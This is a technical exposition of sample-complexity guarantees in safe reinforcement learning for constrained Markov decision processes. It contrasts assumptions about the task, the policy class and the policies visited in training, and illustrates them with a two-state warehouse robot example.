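# Safe reinforcement-learning guarantees that assume nothing about the policies visited in training

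## Constrained decision problems, policy iterates and sample complexity

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing the results. The program starts with no description of its environment. It uses the data it collects to work out a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation so as to gather as much reward as possible over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on how the policy may gather that reward. For example, a warehouse robot should fetch parcels but also limit the time it spends among people. The standard mathematical form of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits to Eitan Altman's 1999 work.

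Theorists ask how much data an algorithm needs to return a near-optimal policy that satisfies the constraints. Every answer depends on assumptions. Some concern only the task, but others concern the intermediate policies the algorithm produces during training, and nobody can check those assumptions by looking at the task.

### The decision problem

A discounted CMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In the notation of Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, a reward function $r_0$ pays between 0 and 1 at each step, and further functions $r_1,\dots,r_m$, one per constraint, pay between −1 and 1. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution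 over actions. Running it produces a trajectory $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$, and each function has a value under the policy:

$$V_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad i=0,\dots,m.$$

The task is to maximise $V_0(\pi)$ subject to $V_i(\pi)\ge 0$ for every constraint $i\ge 1$. The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, so with $\gamma=0.9$ a policy's value is at most ten times the maximum one-step reward. Some papers use a threshold other than zero. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) requires a second value to be at least $b$. Subtracting $(1-\gamma)b$ from that value's reward at each step gives the form above.

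A robot has two states, a dock and an aisle where people walk. In either state it can stay or cross to the other, and crossing always succeeds. It starts in the dock, and $\gamma=0.9$. The reward $r_0$ is 1 for each step in the aisle and 0 for each step in the dock. The constraint function $r_1$ is +1 in the dock and −1 in the aisle, so $V_1\ge 0$ means that the robot spends at most half of its discounted time in the aisle.

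Under a "stay-out" policy, the robot crosses at once and remains in the aisle. A robot already in the aisle would collect $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$, but this one arrives a step later, so $V_0=0.9\times 10=9$. Its constraint value is $+1$ for the first step plus $0.9\times(-10)$ for the rest, so $V_1=-8$. Under a "shuttle" policy, the robot crosses at every step, so $V_0=0.9/(1-0.81)\approx 4.74$ and $V_1=1-0.9+0.81-\dots=1/1.9\approx 0.53$. The first policy violates the constraint by a wide margin, while the second narrowly satisfies it. For larger problems, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula $V^\pi=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r_\pi$, where $P_\pi$ holds the state-to-state probabilities under the policy and $r_\pi$ the expected one-step rewards. This is equivalent to solving a system of linear equations, one per state.

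### Visitation distributions

The visitation distribution of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair. Write $p_k(s,a)$ for the probability that, at step $k$ of a run, the process is in state $s$ and the policy picks action $a$. Then

$$d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots\big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Summed over actions, the aisle's share is 0.9 under the stay-out policy and about 0.47 under the shuttle policy. Now move the expectation inside the sum that defines $V_i$ and group the terms by state-action pair. The result is

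$$V_i(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,r_i(s,a),$$

which is linear in $d_\pi$. For the stay-out policy it gives $10\times 0.9=9$ and $10\times(0.1-0.9)=-8$, as before. (Slips are easy here. Kushwaha and colleagues define visitation frequencies with the factor $1-\gamma$ but leave the compensating $1/(1-\gamma)$ out of the return, which would give the stay-out policy a value of 0.9. With a threshold of zero this does no harm to the constraint. With any other threshold the formula describes a different constraint.)

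Value is not linear in the policy's action probabilities. Suppose the robot always leaves the dock and, once in the aisle, returns with probability $q$ at each step, so that $q=0$ is the stay-out policy and $q=1$ the shuttle. Then $V_0=9/(1+0.9q)$. At $q=0.5$ this is 6.21, while the midpoint of 9 and 4.74 is 6.87. Averaging the two policies' visitation distributions does give 6.87. Dividing each state-action pair's share of the averaged distribution by its state's total, $\pi(a|s)=d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$, gives the policy that produces that distribution, which has $q\approx 0.34$.

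Since reward and constraints are both linear in $d$, a CMDP with known transitions is a linear program. Its variables are the shares $d(s,a)\ge 0$, and besides the constraints they must satisfy one flow equation per state,

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

For the robot, let $x$ be the aisle's share. Then $V_0=10x$ and $V_1=10(1-2x)$, so the best feasible choice is $x=1/2$, with $V_0=5$. One policy that attains this value always leaves the dock and returns with probability 8/9.

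| Policy | Share of time in the aisle | $V_0$ | $V_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave the dock | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Shuttle | 0.47 | 4.74 | 0.53 |
| Leave at once, return with probability 8/9 | 0.50 | 5 | 0 |
| Stay out | 0.90 | 9 | −8 |

The definition allows policies to choose actions randomly because no policy that fixes one action per state reaches 5. Without constraints, randomness would be unnecessary because, as Vaswani and colleagues note, an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy.

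With constraints, the optimal policy also depends on the starting distribution. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, stress that a policy optimal for one starting distribution may fail for another. If the robot starts in the aisle and follows the optimal policy just found, $V_1$ drops from 0 to −1.11.

The constraint is also an average over runs. Under another optimal policy, the robot leaves the dock with probability 1/9 at each step and then stays in the aisle. This policy also has $V_0=5$ and $V_1=0$, even though the robot eventually ends up in the aisle permanently. A rule that must hold at every step is a different, stricter constraint.

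### Policy iterates

A learner does not know $P$, so it cannot write down the linear program. Instead, it usually runs the current policy, estimates the policy's values from the results, adjusts the policy, and repeats. In Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm, the policy depends on a parameter vector $\theta_t$. In each round, the learner runs the policy $n$ times for $H$ steps, averages the discounted sums to estimate every $V_i$, uses the same runs to estimate how each $V_i$ would change with $\theta$, and updates $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$.

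This loop produces two sequences, and people call both a "trajectory". The first is the sequence of states and actions from a single run, such as dock, aisle, dock, dock. The second is the sequence of policies $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$, one per update, which are called the policy iterates. For the robot, a policy iterate is a pair of probabilities, one for leaving the dock and one for leaving the aisle. "Trajectory" is best kept for the states and actions. An assumption about trajectories under one fixed policy can be a fact about the task, but an assumption about the policy iterates depends on the algorithm, its settings and chance.

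An algorithm does not always run its policy iterates in the real environment. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues first collects all its samples from a simulator and builds an estimated model from them. It then computes its whole sequence of policies inside that model, where an unsafe iterate uses computation but causes no real-world harm.

### Sample complexity and how to read a rate

For an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the sample complexity of an algorithm is the number of interactions with the environment that is enough for it to return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

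Most rates contain the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$, and it comes from averaging. Suppose the learner estimates $V_1$ for one policy of the robot from $n$ independent trajectories. Each discounted sum lies between −10 and 10. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded independent quantities strays from its mean, then guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ once $n\ge 200\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. For $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$ that is about 2,950 trajectories. Halving $\varepsilon$ to 0.25 quadruples the number to about 11,800, which is enough to certify that the shuttle policy's 0.53 really is above zero. Cutting $\delta$ tenfold, by contrast, multiplies the number by only 1.6, because $\delta$ enters through a logarithm. (All this is worst-case arithmetic. Nothing about the shuttle policy is random and one long trajectory would settle its value,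 but a learner that does not know the transitions cannot count on that.)

So under $1/\varepsilon^2$ twice the accuracy costs four times the data. Under $1/\varepsilon^4$ it costs sixteen times as much, and under $1/\varepsilon^6$ sixty-four times.

The exponent is only part of a rate. When small violations are acceptable, Vaswani and colleagues need on the order of

$$\frac{SA\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

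samples, where $S$ and $A$ count states and actions. "On the order of" hides constants and further logarithms, so the expression shows how the cost grows and is not itself a sample count. Units differ as well. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, count whole episodes, each of which contains $H$ interactions. And some authors rescale values to lie between 0 and 1, in which case an error of 0.1 on their scale is an error of 1 on the robot's.

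Multipliers that nobody can evaluate in advance are more troublesome. In *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning*, Ju and Lan (2025) point to earlier $1/\varepsilon^2$ results whose multiplier depends on how well every intermediate policy explores, and note that it can be arbitrarily large. The exponent alone is therefore not enough to estimate how much data such a result requires.

### Four ways of getting data

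The difficulty of collecting samples depends on how each sample's starting state is chosen. With a generative model, the learner picks any state and action, and a simulator returns a sample of the next state. Chen and colleagues point out that this removes the need for exploration, because the learner can query any state directly. With episodes and resets, the learner runs a policy for a set number of steps, and the process then restarts from a fixed state or one drawn from a fixed distribution. In a single unbroken stream without resets, the learner influences the next state only through its actions and gets no data from states that its current policy avoids.

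Ju and Lan rank a simulator as stronger than resets, and resets as stronger than a single stream without them. A simulator can imitate the other two, so a method that works on a single stream also works with a simulator, but the reverse does not follow. Ni and Kamgarpour correctly describe their method as simulator-free, but it requires resets because each trajectory starts afresh from $\rho$.

Learning from a fixed dataset falls outside this ranking. The learner receives logs from an earlier policy and cannot collect more data, so what it can learn depends on what the logs cover. For example, if a robot never left its dock while the logs were recorded, the learner cannot use them to determine where actions in the aisle lead.

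### What it can mean to satisfy the constraints

Vaswani and colleagues define two requirements for the policy that the algorithm returns. Under both, its reward value must be within $\varepsilon$ of the constrained optimum. Relaxed feasibility also requires $V_i\ge-\varepsilon$, which allows a small violation, whereas strict feasibility requires $V_i\ge 0$. For the robot with $\varepsilon=0.1$, strict feasibility limits the aisle's share to between 0.49 and 0.50, and relaxed feasibility raises the upper limit to 0.505.

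Neither requirement restricts what happens during training. Many theorems bound the average violation over the policy iterates, which can be zero even when some iterates violate the constraint. If five of the robot's nine policy iterates are the stay-out policy and the other four never leave the dock, the average $V_0$ is $45/9=5$, exactly the optimum. The average $V_1$ is $(-40+40)/9=0$, so the average violation is zero, even though five of the nine policies exceed the limit by 8. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this effect error cancellation and attribute it to real oscillations in a popular family of algorithms, not to loose proofs. They propose summing only the violations, without subtracting slack from other iterates, which makes the total for the nine policies 40 instead of 0.

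Algorithms with averaged guarantees often return a mixture policy, which draws one policy iterate at random and follows it. By linearity, its visitation distribution is the average of the iterates' distributions. In the nine-robot example, this average is the visitation distribution of the policy described earlier, which leaves the dock with probability 1/9 and never returns. The mixture is optimal and strictly feasible, even though more than half of the policies it draws from are infeasible. A last-iterate guarantee applies to the final policy $\pi_T$ itself, which avoids the random draw but still allows earlier policies to violate the constraint.

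Under Ni and Kamgarpour's definition, an algorithm explores safely if $V_i(\pi_t)\ge 0$ for every constraint $i$ and every $t$ from 0 to $T$. When the transitions are unknown, they prove this property with high probability. It matters most when the policy iterates act on real equipment. But it bounds only each policy's expected value, so a single trajectory may still be unsafe.

### Slater's condition

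Nearly all of these guarantees require Slater's condition, which holds when at least one policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies every constraint with a positive margin, so that $V_i(\bar\pi)\ge\xi>0$ for all $i\ge 1$. The largest such $\xi$ over all policies is the Slater margin. The robot's margin is 10, the largest the scale permits, and it is attained by never leaving the dock. If the constraint reward for each step in the dock were 0.05 instead of 1, the margin would fall to 0.5 and the permitted share of aisle time would fall below 5 per cent.

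A small Slater margin makes learning harder. A learner that works from estimates can allow for error by aiming at a tighter constraint, say $V_1\ge 0.6$ instead of $V_1\ge 0$. If the margin is 0.5, no policy meets that target, so the learner has to use a smaller buffer and collect enough data to justify it. The margin also caps the multipliers, which are the weights that primal-dual algorithms put on violations.

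Slater's condition requires a strictly safe policy to exist but places no requirement on the policy iterates, so it is a property of the task. Papers differ in whether the learner must know that policy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show that in the episodic setting a learner that knows a strictly safe policy can keep its violation at zero with arbitrarily high probability, while one that knows only that such a policy exists can keep the violation bounded. Ni and Kamgarpour use the same name for the stronger assumption of a known starting policy with a positive margin. They need this because the first policy iterate must already be safe.

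## Assumptions on the problem, on the policy class and on the policies visited

Slater's condition requires that at least one policy have a certain property, while other conditions require a property of every policy in a set, or of every policy that a run generates. To compare them, let $g(\pi)$ be a quantity that must stay away from zero for a proof to work. In the robot example, $g(\pi)$ is the smallest probability that $\pi$ gives to any action. A learner that takes an action with probability $g$ sees the action's result only about once in $1/g$ visits to that state, so a small $g$ makes learning slow. For a constant $c>0$ fixed in advance, the assumption can take three forms.

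| Type of assumption | Statement | Truth for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-independent | There exists a policy $\pi$ with $g(\pi)\ge c$ | True with $c=0.5$ |
| Class-wide | Every policy $\pi$ in the class $\Pi$ has $g(\pi)\ge c$ | False if $\Pi$ contains all policies |
| Algorithm-dependent | Every policy $\pi_t$ that the run generates has $g(\pi_t)\ge c$ | Depends on the run |

The existence statement is true because a policy that tosses a fair coin in each state satisfies it, but the class-wide statement is false because the shuttle policy never stays put. A designer can make the class-wide statement true with $c=0.05$ by excluding every policy that gives some action a probability below 0.05. With the safety constraint, this exclusion doesn't lower the best value, because the robot can leave the dock with probability 0.95 and the aisle with probability 0.84 and still spend half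 its time in each. Without the constraint, it lowers the best value from 9 to 8.55.

Assuming that a policy exists is rarely useful without also assuming something about where it lies. Slater's condition requires that some policy strictly satisfies the constraints, and Ju and Lan require that an optimal policy explores. A condition on one designated policy also counts as algorithm-independent. For example, *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) requires that a behaviour policy explores. This policy collects the data while the algorithm updates a separate target policy.

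*Efficiently Solving MDPs with Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2020) assumes mixing, a typical class-wide assumption. Under any policy and from any starting state, the state distribution must come close to its long-run form within a fixed number of steps. This is a strong assumption, and even the two-state robot violates it. Under the shuttle policy, the robot alternates between dock and aisle forever, so its distribution never settles.

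### Strength and timing

An assumption about every policy in the class is stronger than the same assumption about only the policies visited in training, because it implies the latter whenever training stays inside the class. Yet one can state the stronger assumption before choosing a batch size, whereas the weaker one concerns policies that do not exist until the algorithm has run. "This theorem assumes less" can therefore mean that its condition is logically weaker or that its condition does not involve the run, and a theorem can assume less than another in one sense but more in the other.

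Ni and Kamgarpour impose several conditions on every policy that satisfies the constraints. These conditions cover a policy iterate only while it is safe, so they must also prove that the iterates remain safe.

Ju and Lan distinguish their condition, which applies to one optimal policy, from conditions on every generated policy or on any policy at all. Their condition and a condition on the iterates do not imply each other. Without its constraint, the robot has a single optimal policy, stay-out, which never returns to the dock, so no optimal policy explores. Yet a run whose action probabilities all stay above 0.05 keeps visiting both states. With the constraint, one optimal policy visits both states forever, but a learner may still generate an iterate that never leaves the dock.

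A condition stated in advance cannot always be verified. A learner that does not know the transition probabilities cannot compute the Slater margin or a mixing time. But an engineer who knows the warehouse can argue that a safe policy exists, and that argument does not depend on the random seed.

The order of the quantifiers also matters in relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy, a condition in Ni and Kamgarpour's paper. The condition concerns a matrix that measures how the policy's parameters change its action probabilities. As written, it requires that for any policy parameter there exists a positive constant below the matrix's smallest non-zero eigenvalue. If the constant may change with the policy, this holds trivially for every non-zero matrix of this type. The convergence bound uses one constant for all policies, and the paper's finding that softmax policies violate the condition as they approach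 determinism makes sense only if the condition does too.

*A Single-Loop Deep Actor-Critic Algorithm for Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Provable Convergence* (2023) moves between the policies visited and the whole policy class within one assumption. It starts from an inequality that holds at every iteration and infers a lower bound that is uniform over the parameter set. Positivity at every iteration does not imply such a bound, since the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is always positive but has no positive lower bound. The inference is valid if the inequality holds on the whole parameter set, the set is closed and bounded (which the paper assumes), and the matrix varies continuously with the policy, but the assumption then covers the whole class.

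### The circularity argument

Ju and Lan object that earlier methods need unknown mixing constants to choose their number of samples, step size and number of iterations. When those constants belong to the policy iterates, the objection becomes an argument from three premises:

1. The user sets the batch size $n$ and the step size $\alpha$ before the run.
2. The theorem's formulas for $n$ and $\alpha$ contain a constant of the policy iterates, such as $c=\min_t g(\pi_t)$.
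3. The iterates depend on $n$, on $\alpha$ and on random samples.

The user therefore needs $c$ to choose the settings, and has to choose the settings before $c$ has a value.

The theorem is still true, because it is conditional. A user can guess $c=0.01$, compute $n$ from the guess, run the algorithm and see whether the guess held, but cannot be sure beforehand that any given number of samples will be enough.

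Premise 3 is true of nearly every learner that collects data with its current policy, but the dependence has limits. Suppose the robot's learner updates a policy by multiplying each action's probability by $e^{\alpha \hat Q}$ and rescaling, where $\hat Q$ is an estimate of the action's value and lies between 0 and 10. One update changes the odds between the two actions in a state by a factor of at most $e^{10\alpha}$. If the odds start even, then after 100 updates with $\alpha=0.01$ every action still has a probability of at least

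$$\frac{1}{1+e^{10}}\approx 0.000045.$$

This is a valid $c$, and the user can compute it before the run, so the circle can be escaped in principle. But the bound is almost useless. To try each action about 100 times in one state, the learner needs about 200 visits if the actions are equally likely, and about 2.2 million if one action's probability is at this floor. The bound also gets worse with longer runs. If the step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ updates, a common choice that Ju and Lan also make, $\alpha T$ grows like $\sqrt T$ and the floor shrinks exponentially in $\sqrt T$.

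Premise 2 fails when the data does not come from the iterates. With a simulator or a fixed behaviour policy, the relevant constant describes the data source and does not change as the learner updates its policy. Premise 2 also fails when a class-wide constant can replace $c$. Premise 1 fails for algorithms that choose their settings while they run.

### Assuming, measuring or proving a bound

The simplest response is to assume a bound. The theorem then takes $c$ as given, and whoever applies it has to find a value for $c$. This is mathematically valid, but it leaves the user to deal with the circularity.

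An algorithm can instead measure the quantity as it runs. Ju and Lan's learner follows its current policy until it has visited every state-action pair whose action the policy takes with non-negligible probability. It then continues long enough to keep the error from cutting off the trajectory small, which takes 44 more steps for $\gamma=0.9$ and a permitted bias of 0.1. Running this rule doesn't require knowing a mixing constant.

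A stopping rule does not limit the waiting time, though. If the robot is in the aisle, follows the stay-out policy and has no resets, it will wait forever to see the dock again. Measurement lets the user run an algorithm without knowing $c$, but a sample-complexity theorem still requires a reason why the wait is short.

That reason can come from a proof that the updates preserve the property. Ju and Lan argue by induction. If the policies so far have kept enough probability on optimal actions, the estimates have little bias, so the next policy also keeps enough probability on those actions.

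Ni and Kamgarpour prove a different kind of bound. The number of trajectories they need to estimate an update grows with the inverse fourth power of the policy's smallest constraint value, so halving that value multiplies the number by 16. This number depends on an iterate, as in premise 2. They then show that, with high probability, no iterate's constraint value falls below a fixed multiple of a parameter that the user sets, and they substitute this lower bound into the formula for the batch size. They measure the step size instead, recomputing it at every update from confidence bounds. The multiple contains a constant from a class-wide constraint qualification, which guarantees a direction back from the boundary. The proof therefore relies on an assumption about the class to avoid one about the run.

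Proofs like these also have to cover every update at once. In Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem, the total probability of failure is at most $mT\delta$ for $m$ constraints and $T$ updates. With one constraint and 1,000 updates, keeping this bound at 0.05 requires $\delta=0.00005$, which makes the batch only about 3.3 times as large as it would be with $\delta=0.05$.

### Yu, Yang, Kolar and Wang's Assumption 3

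The type of assumption a theorem uses is not always obvious. In *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019) minimise $J(\theta)$, the negative of the expected reward, subject to an expected cost $D(\theta)\le D_0$. Neither function need be convex in the policy parameters $\theta$.

At each iteration, the learner runs its current policy and uses the results to build convex quadratic approximations of $J$ and $D$, which it averages with the earlier ones. It then solves the approximate constrained problem and moves part of the way towards the solution. If no parameter satisfies the approximate constraint, the learner minimises the violation instead. *Stochastic Successive Convex Approximation for Non-Convex Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (Liu, Lau and Kananian, 2018) introduced this approach for general optimisation problems with noisy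 constraints.

A learner that minimises its violation step by step can get stuck at an unsafe policy. Suppose the robot always leaves the dock, and a single parameter controls its probability of returning from the aisle. As the parameter increases, this probability rises from 0 to 0.5, falls to 0.3 and then rises to 1. A learner that starts at the low end will stop when the probability reaches 0.5. At that point $V_1=-2.41$, and any small change to the parameter increases the violation, even though a safe policy exists at higher parameter values.

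Assumption 3 excludes such traps. It concerns an auxiliary problem,

$$\min_{\theta,\,a}\; a\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\theta)\le D_0+a,$$

and requires that every stationary point $(\theta_S,a_S)$ of this problem satisfies $D(\theta_S)\le D_0$. (A stationary point is one where the first-order conditions for a minimum hold.) Away from the edge of the parameter set, these are simply the points where the gradient of $D$ is zero. So the assumption rules out every flat point of the expected cost in the interior of the unsafe region, including maxima and saddle points.

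This assumption is class-wide because it covers a set of points that the task and the parameterisation determine, and it doesn't refer to any policy iterate. The parameterisation matters. The same robot satisfies the assumption if the parameter is the return probability itself, because the violation then shrinks steadily as the parameter increases and there is no point where training can get stuck.

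Yu and colleagues nevertheless explain that Assumption 3 keeps the iterates from getting stuck at an infeasible stationary point. Their convergence theorem requires either this assumption or a feasible starting point. They add that any feasible iterate can serve as a new starting point, which makes Assumption 3 unnecessary. Unlike a feasible start, which constrains only one known policy, reaching a feasible point later is a condition on the run.

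They rely on this last condition in their experiment, a linear control problem with 15 state variables and 8 control variables. The run they plot started from an infeasible policy and became feasible after about 100 iterations. Every replicate reached a feasible point, and their comparison with a competing method used 50 replicates. Fifty successes out of fifty are encouraging, but at 95 per cent confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 per cent. Feasible policies were also easy to recognise in this experiment because the constraint has an explicit formula. Without one, a learner has to estimate $D$ from trajectories, and it needs many of them near the boundary.

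The theorem also contains a condition that Yu and colleagues call Slater's condition. It requires some $\theta$ with $\hat D(\theta)<D_0$, where $\hat D$ is the limit of the approximate cost functions along a subsequence of iterates that converges to a point $\tilde\theta$. Despite the words "there exists", this is an algorithm-dependent assumption, because $\hat D$ depends on where the run ends up. Their construction gives

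$$\hat D(\theta)=D(\tilde\theta)+\langle\nabla D(\tilde\theta),\theta-\tilde\theta\rangle+\tau\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2,$$

with $\tau>0$ a constant that the user picks. If $\tilde\theta$ is strictly safe, the condition holds automatically, with $\theta=\tilde\theta$. If $\tilde\theta$ lies on the constraint boundary but inside the parameter set, the condition holds exactly when $\nabla D(\tilde\theta)\neq 0$, since a short step against the gradient then lowers $\hat D$ below $D_0$. One could make the condition class-wide by requiring a non-zero gradient at every such boundary point. The ordinary Slater's condition does not imply this, because a strictly safe policy elsewhere says nothing about the gradient at $\tilde\theta$.

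If all its conditions hold, the theorem establishes that limit points of the run are almost surely stationary points of the original problem. Even then, it does not establish global optimality or bound the sample complexity. Yu and colleagues also state that the algorithm does not guarantee safe exploration.

Liu and colleagues had instead required a feasible start in their main theorem. From an infeasible start, they say, the algorithm converges either to stationary points of the original problem or to an "undesired set" of infeasible stationary points, and they recommend trying several random starts. Assumption 3 in effect assumes that this set is empty. Later work has kept the requirement of a feasible start. The 2023 actor-critic paper includes it, and *Fused Constrained Policy Reuse Optimization for Wireless Resource Allocation* (2026) uses it to exclude undesired stationary points but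 notes that an infeasible start may work in practice.

### The case for conditions on the iterates

A class-wide constant can be zero because of policies that no sensible run comes near. If the robot's action probabilities never fall below 0.2 in a run, it seems wasteful for the analysis to depend on the shuttle policy. A condition on the iterates avoids that dependence.

Assuming a condition on the policies visited also separates the study of convergence from the study of exploration. A theorem of this type establishes how fast an update rule converges when the data is informative enough, so someone else can design a better way to explore and reuse the theorem unchanged. The user can sometimes check the condition after the run. For instance, the learner has access to its own action probabilities, so it can compute $g(\pi_t)$ exactly for every $t$.

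The separation no longer holds when the learner collects data with the policy it is improving. Without the constraint, any robot policy within 0.1 of the best value leaves the aisle with probability at most 0.0125. For a policy within 0.01 of the best value, the limit is about 0.0012. Any $c$ that holds throughout a successful run therefore shrinks in proportion to this gap. Ju and Lan note more generally that an assumption of sufficient action exploration may fail because the policy may converge to a deterministic optimum.

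Checking the assumptions after training also has limits. Mixing rates depend on the unknown transitions, and Ju and Lan note that existing procedures for estimating them lack finite-sample guarantees when the relevant quantities are unknown. The data also contain no record of states that the run never reached, so a run that explored badly can look as if it explored well.

Even when the condition can be checked exactly, a theorem that assumes it holds in every run does not automatically apply to an algorithm that meets it only in some runs. The proof first has to be extended, for example by stopping the analysis at the first violation. The extended theorem would bound the probability that a run both passes the check and returns a bad policy. If that bound is 0.05 and only one run in ten passes, up to half of the passing runs could return a bad policy.

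## Conditions that every visited policy explores

A policy-gradient method improves its policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the policy's value fastest. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, that direction is

$$\nabla V(\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d_\theta(s,a)\,A^{\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s).$$

The advantage $A^\theta(s,a)$ is the gain from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the current policy, over following the current policy throughout. The visitation distribution $d_\theta$ multiplies every term in the update, so a state that the current policy rarely reaches has little influence, however much the learner could gain there. Such a state also supplies few samples. A convergence proof has to rule out the possibility that the remaining improvement lies in such a state, and many proofs do so by assuming that every policy visited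 in training explores.

### The performance difference lemma

A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, shows where this need comes from. In the form for rewards, without the regularisation term that Ju and Lan include, it reads

$$V^{\pi'}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{q}d^{\pi'}_s(q)\sum_a\pi'(a|q)\,A^{\pi}(q,a),$$

where $d^{\pi'}_s(q)$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi'$ spends in state $q$ after starting in $s$. The advantages are those of $\pi$, but the weights come from the states that $\pi'$ visits.

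To check the lemma on the robot example, let $\pi$ be the shuttle policy and $\pi'$ the stay-out policy. They differ only in the aisle, where staying for one step and then shuttling is worth 5.74, while always shuttling is worth 5.26. The advantage of staying is therefore 0.474. The stay-out policy spends 0.9 of its time in the aisle, so the lemma gives a difference of $10\times 0.9\times 0.474\approx 4.26$, which matches the direct calculation, $9-4.74$.

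Now let $\pi'$ be an optimal policy $\pi^*$, with visitation distribution $d^*$. The lemma then expresses the current policy's shortfall as an average over the states that the optimal policy visits, while the learner's data come from the states that the current policy visits. To pass from one to the other, write $g(q)=\max_a A^\pi(q,a)$ for the largest one-step improvement available in state $q$. This is never negative, because the advantages average to zero under $\pi$. Hence

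$$V^{*}-V^{\pi}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_q d^*(q)g(q)\le\Big(\max_q\frac{d^*(q)}{d^\pi(q)}\Big)\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_q d^\pi(q)g(q).$$

The last factor is the improvement measurable in the learner's own data, and the maximum in front of it is the mismatch ratio. If the ratio is 50 and the measurable improvement is 0.1, the true shortfall could be as large as 5.

Suppose the robot leaves the dock with probability $p$ at each step and then stays in the aisle. Without the safety constraint, the ratio is $0.1/p+0.9$, which is 10.9 for $p=0.01$ and 100.9 for $p=0.001$. It grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0.

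When runs can start in any state, the mismatch ratio has a bound that does not depend on the current policy. Every policy spends at least a share $(1-\gamma)\rho(q)$ of its time in state $q$, because a fraction $\rho(q)$ of runs begin there. The ratio is therefore at most $\max_q d^*(q)/((1-\gamma)\rho(q))$. For every policy, this bound is $0.95/0.05=19$ if half the robot's runs start in the aisle, and infinite if all of them start in the dock. With a good starting distribution, the condition therefore depends on the task rather than the algorithm, but this requires placing the robot in the aisle, among people, before it has learned to act safely there.

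### What it costs to evaluate one policy

Learners that work from a single unbroken stream of data cannot rely on a starting distribution, so their proofs use two other constants of each policy iterate $\pi_t$. If the robot follows $\pi_t$ forever and its state distribution settles, the limit is the stationary distribution $\nu_t$. The first constant is the stationary floor $\underline\nu_t$, which is the smallest entry of $\nu_t$. The second is the mixing rate $\rho_t$ (unrelated to the starting distribution $\rho$), which measures how fast the distribution settles. Ju and Lan require that, from any starting state, the total difference from $\nu_t$ after $\tau$ steps be at most $C\rho_t^{\tau+1}$ for some constant $C$. A value of $\rho_t$ near 1 means slow mixing.

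To evaluate $\pi_t$, the learner has to visit each relevant state-action pair at least once. In the long run, the policy spends a share $\lambda=\pi_t(a|s)\,\nu_t(s)$ of its time at the pair $(s,a)$. After roughly $\log(2C/\lambda)/(1-\rho_t)$ steps, the initial state matters so little that the chance of being at the pair is at least $\lambda/2$. So each block of that many steps gives at least that chance of a visit, and the learner needs about $2/\lambda$ blocks on average. Multiplying the two gives a wait of at most about

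$$\frac{2\log(2C/\lambda)}{(1-\rho_t)\,\nu_t(s)\,\pi_t(a|s)}$$

steps. This is how $1/((1-\rho_t)\underline\nu_t)$ enters the cost.

For the robot, the product $(1-\rho_t)\nu_t(\text{aisle})$ is the probability of leaving the dock. Let $a$ be that probability and $b$ the probability of leaving the aisle, with $a+b\le 1$. Then $\rho_t=1-a-b$ and the aisle's stationary share is $a/(a+b)$, so the product equals $a$. Its inverse, $1/a$, is the expected number of steps before a robot in the dock reaches the aisle.

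Outside that range, the constant can be misleading. A robot that leaves each of two states with probability 0.99 visits each one about every other step, but its distribution over the states alternates for a long time before settling. Its mixing rate is 0.98 and its constant is 100, although the expected wait to reach the other state is about one step.

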